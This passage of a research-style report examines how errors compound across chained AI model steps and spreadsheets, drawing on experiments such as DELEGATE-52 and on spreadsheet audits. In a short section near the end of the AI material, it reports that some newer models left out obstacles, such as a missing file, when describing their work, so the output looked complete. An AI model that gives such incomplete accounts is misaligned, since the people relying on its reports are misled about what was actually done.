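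The experiment used 160 such tasks and eight models, which gave 1,280 runs for each safeguard. One safeguard, a lock, kept the agent on the first record identified. Another, a re-check, made a second call to a model before each action, giving it the original request and the list of candidate records. If this call returned a different record, the software replaced the agent's choice.

| Safeguard | Actions on the wrong record | Needless questions to the user | Tasks with every action on the right record |
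|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Re-check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Re-check by a small model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

A lock is a reasonable idea, because agents that start with the right record can later act on a wrong one. This happened in 18% of tasks when the researchers planted no error, and the lock eliminated it. But when agents started with the wrong record, the lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that the direction of this result is partly built in, because a lock on the wrong record can only carry it forward. The experiment does measure how large the effect is.

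Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest increase, 8.5-fold, from 52 wrong actions without the lock to 442 with it. Its ratio is high because it usually recovered from the planted error when nothing stopped it. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took more wrong actions under the lock, 498, but its increase was only 2.6-fold because it took 191 without the lock.

The lock did the most damage in tasks whose last step depended on the chosen record, such as emailing the account's owner. Wrong actions in those tasks rose from 61 to 1,011. The email goes to the actual owner of the wrong account, so this is a derived error, and looking up the owner again would return the same person. Similarly, an office that makes every document take its figures from one master spreadsheet prevents copying mistakes, but a wrong figure in the spreadsheet will be wrong in every document that uses it.

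The re-check by a small model, Amazon's Nova Micro, cut wrong actions by 79%. It was a source check in this report's terms, because it went back to the original request and ignored everything the agent had concluded since. The checker didn't have to be a better model than the agent. When Nova Micro was the agent, it took 208 wrong actions with no safeguard and only one when a second call to Nova Micro checked its choices. The second call probably helped because it never saw the planted line. The researchers did not test a checker that could see the history, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from leaving the history out.

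With the re-check, needless questions almost tripled, and the share of tasks with every action on the right record fell slightly. Some of the reduction in wrong actions may therefore come from agents that stopped to ask instead of acting. Suresh Babu and Indukuri point out that asking may be sensible when the history contradicts the request. Checking was also easier in this test than it would be for a revenue figure, because the checker chose from a short list of records invented for the test, while someone checking a revenue figure has to find the right page first.

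### When the later step is at fault

Planting an error guarantees that the early step is wrong, but when errors occur naturally, the later steps may be the bigger problem. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used a chain of models to turn peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into reference material for testing AI reviewers. One step sorted reviewers' comments into categories, such as experimental design or quality of writing. Where an author had disputed a comment, a later step used the meta-review (the senior reviewer's summary) to help decide who was right. PhD students then checked the results for 50 papers by hand.

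Weighted by comment length, the later step was wrong 31.4% of the time when the category was right and 47.5% when the category was wrong, so errors did carry over. But only 11% of the text had a wrong category, and that text contained 15.7% of the later step's errors. That share overstates the effect of wrong categories, because many of those errors would have happened anyway. If wrong categories caused the entire 16-point difference, correcting them all would have removed only about 5% of the later step's errors.

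The true effect may be smaller still. Deng and colleagues note that some papers are harder to judge, and an ambiguous comment can confuse both steps without one error causing the other. The chain settled disputes correctly about 80% of the time for accepted papers, compared with 50% for rejected ones. The researchers also examined a longer path through a step that grouped similar comments, but only two items had flawed inputs, too few to measure an effect.

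These results are compatible with those of Singh and Pawar, because the steps in the two chains depend on each other to different degrees. A comment's category has little bearing on whether the comment is right, so a later model can get the category wrong and still settle the dispute. By contrast, the supplier's revenue completely determines the ratio. Deciding who was right was also the hardest task in the Deng chain, so most errors arose there. To decide where to put a check, a manager needs to know how often each step goes wrong and how much the next step relies on it.

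In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) even found some improvement along the chain. They ran 500 chains on ten subjects with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and broke each answer into separate claims. In chains of three models, a hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. These models had more opportunity to repair errors than Singh and Pawar's because each received the original question and all the earlier answers, rather than only the previous text.

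Factual accuracy fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, which makes the improvement less clear. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely a claim resembles a verified reference fact, so a later model could lower the score by using more familiar wording or dropping unusual claims, without making the answer more accurate. A statement with a wrong revenue figure may also get a low score, because it differs from the true statement by only two digits.

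Researchers can also start from a failure and work back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this for 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. In one collection of failures, fabricated facts typically surfaced after five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. The supplier's swapped digits are an example of a misread observation.

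Twenty-nine of the failed runs used Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent directs several others. In 90% of these runs, there was evidence against the error, but no agent used it. The coordinator noted a problem in its log in 41% of them, but no effective response followed, much as Singh and Pawar's end check led to no correction. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the agents repaired.

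### Error amplification and team structure

In some pipelines, several agents work in parallel, discuss their answers or report to a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models, with equal computing budgets. It reports that independent agents, whose answers a program joins without comparing them, amplify errors 17.2 times. Teams in which all the agents talk to one another amplify them 7.8 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times.

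These numbers estimate, from the text that the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. They do not mean that a team gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper puts the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average, compared with 37.0% for independent agents, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 47.7% for teams that discuss. Independent agents thus failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while the other two kinds of team failed about as often as a single agent. Amplification by itself had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

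The independent agents never saw each other's work, so errors could not spread between them. Their result is better evidence about a final step that combines answers without checking them than about errors passing through a pipeline.

The type of task mattered far more than the average suggests. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task where each move depended on the last, the same arrangement cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A credit pipeline contains both kinds of work. Agents can read several years of accounts in parallel, but they can't calculate the ratio until they have the figures.

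Coordinators also reduced some errors more than others. Failures to use information that the agents had already established fell from 15.8–25.2% with single agents to 8.3% with a coordinator. Numerical errors fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A coordinator that reads several reports can detect an omission in one of them, but a plausible wrong number may look fine in all of them.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) is less favourable to coordinators. It models an error as an infection and tracks how much of a team it reaches. Errors spread faster in teams with a central hub than in decentralised ones, but by the end they had reached 100% of the team in the first case and 98% in the second. The apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues comes largely from differences in what the central agent does. A coordinator that compares reports can stop an error made by one member, while a hub that passes on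 whatever it receives will send its own error to everyone.

When Yu and colleagues put false information into the input that a team of agents shared, the team's structure also affected how much its accuracy fell. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the false information cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages across the team, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

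## Experiments in which a model edits the same document many times

Researchers can measure the mistakes that models make on their own by having a model edit a correct document repeatedly and comparing the result with the original. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues did this with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, subtitles, recipes, crystal structures and computer code.

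### An edit followed by its inverse

Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every edit would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each instruction with another that undoes it. A model that follows both perfectly ends up with the original document, so a program can grade the result by comparing it with the original. Each pair is a round trip and counts as two interactions. Every interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current files and one instruction, but no record of earlier edits or copy of the original.

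One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into one file for each expense category and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. In other pairs of instructions, the model has to split the ledger by who received each reimbursement, convert the amounts to euros, or rewrite the ledger in another accounting program's format. The model also receives five related files that it doesn't need, such as the organisation's reimbursement policy.

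A program then splits the ledger into its entries and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the original content has returned. Each kind of document has its own scoring program. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but lowers the score if 200 g becomes 800 g.

If the model leaves a ledger entry out of every file, or miscopies an amount, the merged ledger will be wrong and the score will fall. But if the model puts a train ticket in the file for food, the merge will return it to its proper place and the score will stay at 100, even though anyone who used the food file before the merge would have had the wrong total. The score therefore measures how well the content survives editing, not whether the model did each edit correctly. Partial work can also raise the score, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. GPT 5.4 classified 16.7% of a sample of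 12,409 edits as only partly done.

### Losses after 20 interactions

The main experiment used 310 sets of real documents and 19 models. Each model made ten round trips with each set, or 20 interactions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 80.9, followed by Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1 and GPT 5.4 with 71.5. The 19 models together lost about half of the content.

Scores differed widely between kinds of document. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a kind of document if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only kind for which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini met it for 11 of the 52 kinds. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats, including earnings statements, which are similar to the company accounts in the supplier case. In tests of single round trips, GPT 5.2 also preserved repetitive,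 heavily structured documents modestly better than prose.

If every round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first, the scores would follow the series rule. Gemini scored 96.8 after one round trip, so after ten it would score 100 × 0.968^10, or about 72. The table shows the same comparison for four other models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20, predicted by the series rule | After 20, measured |
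|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

All five did better than the rule predicts. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard cases would produce this pattern even if no errors were repaired. Suppose three-quarters of the documents lost nothing and the rest lost 12.8% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average score would be 96.8 after one round trip and 81 after ten, very close to Gemini's results.

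Repetition probably matters too, because a document may degrade less when it goes through the same conversion repeatedly than when the changes vary. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. Gemini's scores stayed close to the series rule for six round trips (83.9, against a prediction of 82) and hardly fell after the eighth. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had models repeat one pair of instructions ten times. GPT 5.4 finished that test with 87.1, compared with 66.9 on the same documents when the instructions varied.

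The series rule greatly overestimates the loss over longer runs. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, again by repeating instructions, and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7, whereas the rule would have given about 5. They stress that no model's losses levelled off, but GPT 5.4's losses did slow, from 27 points in the first 20 interactions to 14 in the next 80.

A short test can also mislead someone choosing between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had almost the same score after two interactions, but after 20 the one that had started slightly ahead was 16 points behind. The three best models after two interactions were also the three best after 20, so the short test separated strong models from weak ones but could not rank models with similar scores.

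### Rare, large losses

Most round trips did little damage, but a few did a great deal. The average scores don't show this, because they decline smoothly and so suggest that models make a few small mistakes in every edit. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. They attribute about 80% of the total loss to these failures, and their detailed results put the share between 81% and 97%, depending on the model. Stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer round trips.

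The series rule applies more directly to critical failures than to average scores, because it concerns the chance that every step succeeds. Gemini had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant, 49% of its runs would have had at least one critical failure by the tenth round trip, but only 38% did. For GPT 5.4, the rule predicts 78%, and the measured figure was 55%. The rule therefore overstates the damage here too, probably for the same reasons.

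This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. After the first round trip, 93.5% of Gemini's runs had no critical failure, but more than a third eventually had one. Some large failures should still be easy to catch. Comparing a ledger's total before and after each edit would reveal most missing entries and altered amounts, though not a payment with the wrong date or recipient.

Scores occasionally went up. Gemini's runs lost an average of 22.2 points in the round trips that lowered scores, but ended only 19.1 points below the original. Other round trips must have restored about 3 points, perhaps by putting damaged formatting back into a form the scoring program could read. Jamshidi and colleagues' chains seemed to repair far more with the original question available.

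Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document to separate deletion from corruption. If a ledger of 100 entries ends up with 95 entries and a score of 85, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and the other 10 to corruption. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Combining these shares with the final scores gives a rough estimate of the points each model lost to deletion and corruption. GPT 4o, which finished with 14.7, lost about 61 points to deletion and 24 to corruption. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption, so most of the improvement was in deletion. These totals somewhat understate the improvement in corruption, because GPT 4o deleted so much that it had less left to corrupt. Of the content that remained, GPT 4o corrupted about three-fifths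 and Claude about a fifth. These estimates assume that shares measured on 38 kinds of document apply to all 52.

The method can also misclassify deletion as corruption. If a model drops five of 100 entries and invents five others, the count stays at 100 and all the damage looks like corruption. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. The two models are much closer on this measure than on the first, and corruption was the more common failure for both. GPT 4o's deletions were probably fewer but larger, as when a model stops writing halfway through a file.

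A model that compares the edited document with the original doesn't reliably notice this damage. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. The rank correlation between its ratings and those of the scoring programs was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length and the model couldn't rely on missing text to detect damage. Model judges tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that looked much like the original. However, a single overall rating is a much cruder check than comparing the documents entry by entry.

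### Longer documents, spare files and basic tools

Longer documents degraded more. GPT 5.4 edited ledgers, calendars, playlists, satellite records and spreadsheets in six sizes. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The gap had been only 7 points after two interactions. Laban and colleagues describe the effect of length as snowballing, but the widening gap doesn't show that damage makes further damage more likely, because it would widen even if each document kept losing a constant share of its content. There were only five documents of each size, so the intermediate results are noisy.

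Files that the model didn't need also lowered its score. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them, although they had made almost no difference after two. An office that attaches a whole client folder to every request may therefore get less accurate results.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse than in the main experiment, where they had to write out the whole document after every edit. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and the average drop was about 6 points. This is surprising because writing out the whole document gives a model a chance to alter every line, while a model that can run code or change one line at a time can leave the rest of the file alone.

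The models made little use of the tools' main advantage. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%, and they wrote most of the other files directly. They also had to process two to five times as much input, which can itself reduce accuracy. Many of the tasks don't suit a short program. For example, dividing a ledger into expense categories requires reading each entry and deciding where it belongs.

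### Objections to the test

Reversible edits differ from ordinary office work, since accountants don't repeatedly split a ledger into categories and merge it again. To make some edits reversible, the instructions require the model to keep extra records, such as a file listing the original order of a document's sections. A mistake in that file damages the restored document, though an ordinary user would never have asked for the file. This makes the models look worse than they would in an office. However, merging a ledger also hides any entries the model put in the wrong category, which makes the models look better. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

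Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to reversible edits. *DocOps* (2026) tests agents on 210 editing tasks in native file formats and checks the finished files with fixed rules. Agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps or preserve more of the document's structure. However, the tasks are separate, so they don't show how damage builds up in one document over many edits.

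In a follow-up, Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and says the scores measure neither task completion nor user satisfaction. It also warns against treating the basic tools as representative of commercial systems designed for particular kinds of work. Microsoft says those systems can reduce the losses by verifying results and using specialised tools. That is plausible, but the follow-up gives no measurements of the reduction.

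The lack of checkpoints in DELEGATE-52 matters most for a document pipeline. The model never saw the original again, whereas most offices keep the original ledger and anyone who suspects a problem can go back to it. A final score of 71.5 therefore estimates how much survives 20 interactions when nobody checks the work. It doesn't measure how much would survive if someone compared the ledger with the original after every fifth edit.

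### Newer models and safer ways of editing

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models, so Gemini's 80.9 is still the best known result. It is probably out of date, since GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, tested in a version 16 months newer, scored 71.5. Models from the GPT-6 generation may well score higher still, but corruption has fallen more slowly than the overall score has risen.

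A model can specify an edit by quoting the text to replace, giving line numbers, or naming the section to rewrite. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares these methods using 640 edits to real Python files. When the model quoted the exact text, the edit either went to the right place or failed with an error. When it gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by a single line, the edit silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Rewriting a function by name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because some files contained two functions with the same name. When the quoted text only had to be similar to the text in the file, 2.3% of single changes went silently wrong, but the rate reached 39% when an edit made several changes at once.

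Quoting surrounding text isn't always enough to put an edit in the right place. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) examines changes to configuration files, which control how software runs. The correct change was already known, and the model only had to write it as a diff, a list of lines to add and remove with a few neighbouring lines for context. A strict program rejected almost all the diffs from the strongest model, mostly because of wrong line numbers. A tolerant program accepted 96%, but 14% to 20% of the diffs it applied produced the wrong result without an error message. Configuration files tend to repeat lines, which may be why the context matched in the wrong place.

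The paper recommends that the model supply only the name of the field and its new value, and that ordinary software make the change. In the supplier case, a model would propose a revenue figure and the software would write it into one cell. The rest of the spreadsheet would stay unchanged, but the figure could still be wrong.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a further safeguard by turning an instruction into a contract that specifies what the model may change and in which version of the document. The system saves the edited document only if it is identical to the version shown in a preview. In a 900-case stress test on documents in LaTeX, a format common in scientific writing, the contracts let through no faults, while each method that applied changes without such controls let through more than a hundred. A safe form of whole-file replacement succeeded in fewer than 5% of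 tasks. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to small, local edits and don't claim that the new text is correct.

These methods protect the parts of a document that an edit shouldn't change. They would help a model correct one ledger entry, but would help much less when it has to split the whole ledger by category, which is closer to the tasks in DELEGATE-52. GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that split, merged or classified content than on local changes to text.

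For work that involves the whole document, how a system stores its progress may matter more. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) tests nine combinations of model and set-up on converting legislation into a structured format. Results varied most when a single agent kept all its intermediate work in one long session. Only a full pipeline, which saved intermediate results and passed them explicitly from one agent to the next, eliminated the worst conversions. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that basic tools didn't help and Microsoft's point that better systems might. But according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, no controlled comparison has yet separated the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

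### Repeated translation and repeated summaries

Rewriting can damage a text even when nobody asks for its content to change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 short passages from each of three collections of books, film scripts and news, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the facts in each version against the original.

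Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 remained in every round while its currency and meaning changed, so a checker who only searched the final text for that number would have missed the errors.

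The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. For news articles, both models lost facts about five times as fast through Thai as through French. Two models in the same chain didn't correct each other. The mixed chain was slightly worse than either model alone for French, and fell between the two for Thai. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but did not prevent it. The models were small even for 2025, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current ones.

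Newer models still lose information when they repeatedly summarise. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), successive agents explored a designed world, and each left a 300-character note for the next. A new agent that received the complete record of earlier work did about as well as the agent that had done the work, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. Most of the loss at hand-offs came from writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record, even though the notes were the same length either way. In the worlds where hand-offs caused the most loss, this accounted for 70% of it for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra.

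A credit memo based on a summary of a summary has the same weakness, and the remedy is to give the writer the accounts as well. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Codex used to summarise its work whenever a session became too long, and each summary could leave out details such as why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can keep notes that carry over without being summarised again and again.

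### Whether errors cause more errors

A model may also be more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier errors. Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it self-conditioning. Using a larger model didn't remove it, but models that reasoned before answering were much less susceptible.

DELEGATE-52 is a poor test of self-conditioning because every edit starts a new session, in which the model receives the damaged document but not the conversation in which the damage occurred. If damaged documents caused further mistakes, the effect was too weak to show in the average scores, which fell more slowly as the runs went on.

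Earlier damage sometimes made a later edit impossible. GPT 5.4 judged that 8% of the edit instructions from round trips that scored below 20 could no longer be followed, typically because the content they referred to was gone. A model that receives such an instruction should report the problem so that someone can go back to an earlier version.

Newer models don't always report obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. If the travel expenses file is missing and the model merges the others without comment, the ledger will look complete, but its total will be too low. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

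## Audits and inspection experiments on spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is a small document pipeline. Each formula takes inputs from other cells and passes its result on, so one wrong cell can change a total several sheets away. Researchers have studied the errors people make in spreadsheets since the 1980s, and probably know more about them than about errors in any other office document. In an experiment, many people can build a spreadsheet from the same description, and researchers can check each cell against the right answer. Auditors can also check a working spreadsheet formula by formula.

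The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells in which an error originates. It excludes errors carried over from other cells, so in the supplier case the revenue of €8.4m would count as one error, but the ratio of 0.29 would not be counted.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory experiments in which a total of 967 people worked alone. Under the series rule, even a rate this low makes a wrong result likely. The table uses figures from *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) and counts only original formulas, not copies.

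| Original formulas | Chance of at least one error if 2% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

Small spreadsheets follow the series rule fairly closely. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists one experiment with a cell error rate of 4.6%, in which 86% of the spreadsheets were wrong, and another with a rate of 2.1%, in which 42% were wrong. The rule gives those shares for spreadsheets of about 42 and 26 cells, and most spreadsheets in these experiments had between 25 and 50 cells.

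### Audits of working spreadsheets

Working spreadsheets often have thousands of formulas, so the rule predicts that nearly all of them contain errors. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) cites a compilation by Panko in which auditors found errors in 94% of 88 operational spreadsheets. The average cell error rate was 5.2% across the 43 spreadsheets with a rate available.

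Both figures depend on what the auditors counted as an error and how thoroughly they searched. In an earlier table by Panko, only 24% of 367 spreadsheets had errors. Most of those 367 spreadsheets came from a 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require more tax, and found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets. In audits from 1997 onwards, the share with errors was 91%. The definition of an error can't explain the whole difference, because the accountants Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, and still found that 91% had errors. Panko attributes the higher share to better auditing methods. The choice of spreadsheets may also matter, since a firm is more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet it is worried about.

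Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, studied 25 spreadsheets after an earlier audit of 50. The earlier audit covered 270,722 formula cells and, as Bradley and McDaid report, found errors in 1.79% of them. About half of those cells gave the right result but used a risky method, such as a number typed into a formula. Each instance of error covered about ten cells on average, as happens when someone copies a wrong formula along a row. That makes roughly 480 separate mistakes. The rate therefore depends on the definition:

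| What counts as an error | Share of formula cells |
|---|---|
| Wrong results and risky methods | 1.79% |
| Wrong results only | 0.87% |
| Separate mistakes, counting copies once | About 0.18% |

None of these rates is directly comparable with the 5.2% average, which combines studies that used different measures. One of those studies looked only at high-risk formulas.

Panko thinks Powell and colleagues missed many errors. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets, while inspections that took about a week of one person's time found cell error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. They also had no contact with the people who built the spreadsheets, so they accepted a suspicious formula when they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

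In Powell and colleagues' study of 25 spreadsheets, two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently, then asked its developer about every doubtful formula. Without the developers, they would have had to guess which issues were errors. They raised 381 issues, of which only 117 turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practice or not errors at all.

The errors were very unevenly distributed. Nine spreadsheets had none, including all five from a small consulting firm, while two from another organisation together had 66. If the 117 errors had fallen at random across the 25 spreadsheets, each spreadsheet would probably have had at least one. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular spreadsheet. People did not seem to take more care with spreadsheets where mistakes could do more harm. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice,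 while some of the most error-prone ones calculated tax liabilities in the billions.

Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell in a formula held the same number as the right one. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for 66 errors, and 47 of those changed the figure by less than 10%. Only ten of the 25 spreadsheets had an error that affected any result, although the largest effect was over $100 million. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch the important outputs and correct the errors that affect them.

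Some of the harmless errors could still cause trouble later. A reference to the wrong cell has no effect while both cells hold the same number, but it will give a wrong result once the numbers differ, as can happen when an office reuses last year's spreadsheet with new figures. A small effect can also matter if it moves a ratio across a limit, as in the credit decision.

Powell and colleagues also found that most spreadsheets didn't document where their data came from, and that there was no practical way to check it. Auditing the formulas is therefore only a consistency check for figures that someone typed in, such as the supplier's €8.4m.

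### How many errors inspectors find

People enter formulas with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Panko, but are much worse at finding the errors that remain. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60% of the errors on average.

Detection varies greatly with the kind of error. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) describe an experiment by Warren Anderson, who planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet. He gave it to 65 people with an average of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience and ran 11 auditing tools on it. People found 37% of the errors on average and the tools found 27%. The table shows six of the errors.

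| Planted error | Found by people | Found by auditing tools |
|---|---|---|
| A formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A formula contains 25 instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

The typing error in the data is the closest match to the supplier's swapped digits, and two-thirds of the inspectors missed it. That is much worse than Panko's rough guide would suggest, which gives detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the design of the whole model, including omissions. The omitted variable doesn't fit the guide either, since 58% of people found it. An omission may be easier to find when the rest of the formula suggests what is missing than when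 a budget leaves out a whole category of cost and nothing on the sheet points to it.

Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than others but found no more errors. In another experiment, described in Panko's 2000 paper, developers' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% of them had made one.

That paper also warns against relying on a quick look to see whether the results seem reasonable. People who find a few errors this way feel that they are good at finding them, and people who find none feel that the spreadsheet is correct. Either way, they can end up trusting a spreadsheet that still contains errors.

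In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If team members had missed errors independently of one another, the teams would have missed about 5% of the errors rather than 17%, so members must have tended to miss the same ones. Even so, working in teams helped most with the errors that were hardest to find.

The teams used code inspection, a method from software development. The author first explains the code to a team, whose members then go through it separately before combining their findings. Inspectors work for about an hour at a time and cover roughly 100 lines an hour, because they miss more errors when they work faster or longer. Software teams typically find 60% to 80% of errors this way. Aurigemma and Panko estimate that inspecting a commercial spreadsheet takes a team of three to five about 50 hours per person.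 Few offices could spend that much time on an ordinary credit decision.

People can also work together earlier, while they build the spreadsheet. In one experiment that Panko lists, 86% of the spreadsheets built by individuals were wrong, compared with 27% of those built by groups of three.

### Auditing software and natural errors

Auditing tools mark cells that look suspicious, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours. In a 2001 test with 17 planted errors, the best tool caught 84%, which would make it better than most human inspectors. Aurigemma and Panko suspected that the researchers had planted errors the tools were designed to find, so they tested two tools on errors that students had made while building a two-year income forecast from a written description.

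The 44 spreadsheets contained 97 such errors. Five other students ran Excel's error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional on the spreadsheets. They already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether the software had marked them in a useful way. It had done so in five of 970 cases, or 0.5%. A separate group of students, who each inspected one spreadsheet without software, found 54 of the 97 errors.

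The students made 84% of the errors by planning the wrong calculation and then entering it correctly, which leaves a tool little to flag. People found 48% of these planning errors and 69% of the errors in carrying out a correct plan.

In the audit of 50 spreadsheets by Powell and colleagues, by contrast, software tools accounted for about 80% of the errors found. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Powell and colleagues measured the tools' share of only the errors that the auditors found, and they ran the tools first. If both the tools and the auditors missed most planning errors, the tools' share would still be high. Maps showing the pattern of formulas on each sheet alone accounted for 43% of the errors found, and Aurigemma and Panko didn't test these maps. Their spreadsheets also came from students, whose errors may differ from those of people who build spreadsheets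 for a living.

The result is a reason for caution about every experiment that plants errors, including those on chains of language models, because a check can catch the mistakes researchers think of and still miss many that people or models make.

### Errors that reached a decision

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Ordinary mistakes with formulas, data entry and moving data caused 71 of them. The collection shows how some of these errors came to affect decisions, but it can't show how often such errors occur, because it leaves out those that people quietly corrected or never noticed.

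In a 2010 paper, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries grow much more slowly when their public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Governments widely cited this finding to justify austerity. But one of the paper's averaging formulas left out five countries because its range stopped too soon. The resulting average looked like any other growth rate, so a reader of the published paper could not have seen that countries were missing. Herndon and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, found the error by obtaining the spreadsheet and examining the formula. By then the finding had been influencing policy for several years. Herndon and colleagues also disputed other parts of the method, so the spreadsheet error was only one reason to doubt the conclusion.

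In 2012, JPMorgan measured trading risk with a model in which a formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so a mistake like this can halve the result without making it look strange. The model understated the risk. Staff maintained it by copying and pasting figures by hand, and the bank had approved it under pressure. The approval missed the error and gave the risk figures credibility. The bank described the error in the 2013 report of its own inquiry, after the model had been in use.

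A shifted row in an Excel file led California to overpay one of its counties, Sutter, in 2026. The state used the file to distribute education funds, and the county got roughly $105 million when it should have got $25 million. The county, at the end of the chain, noticed the extra money and returned it. It had its own expectation of how much it should receive, which the error hadn't affected. A shift between two rows with similar amounts would have been much harder to notice.

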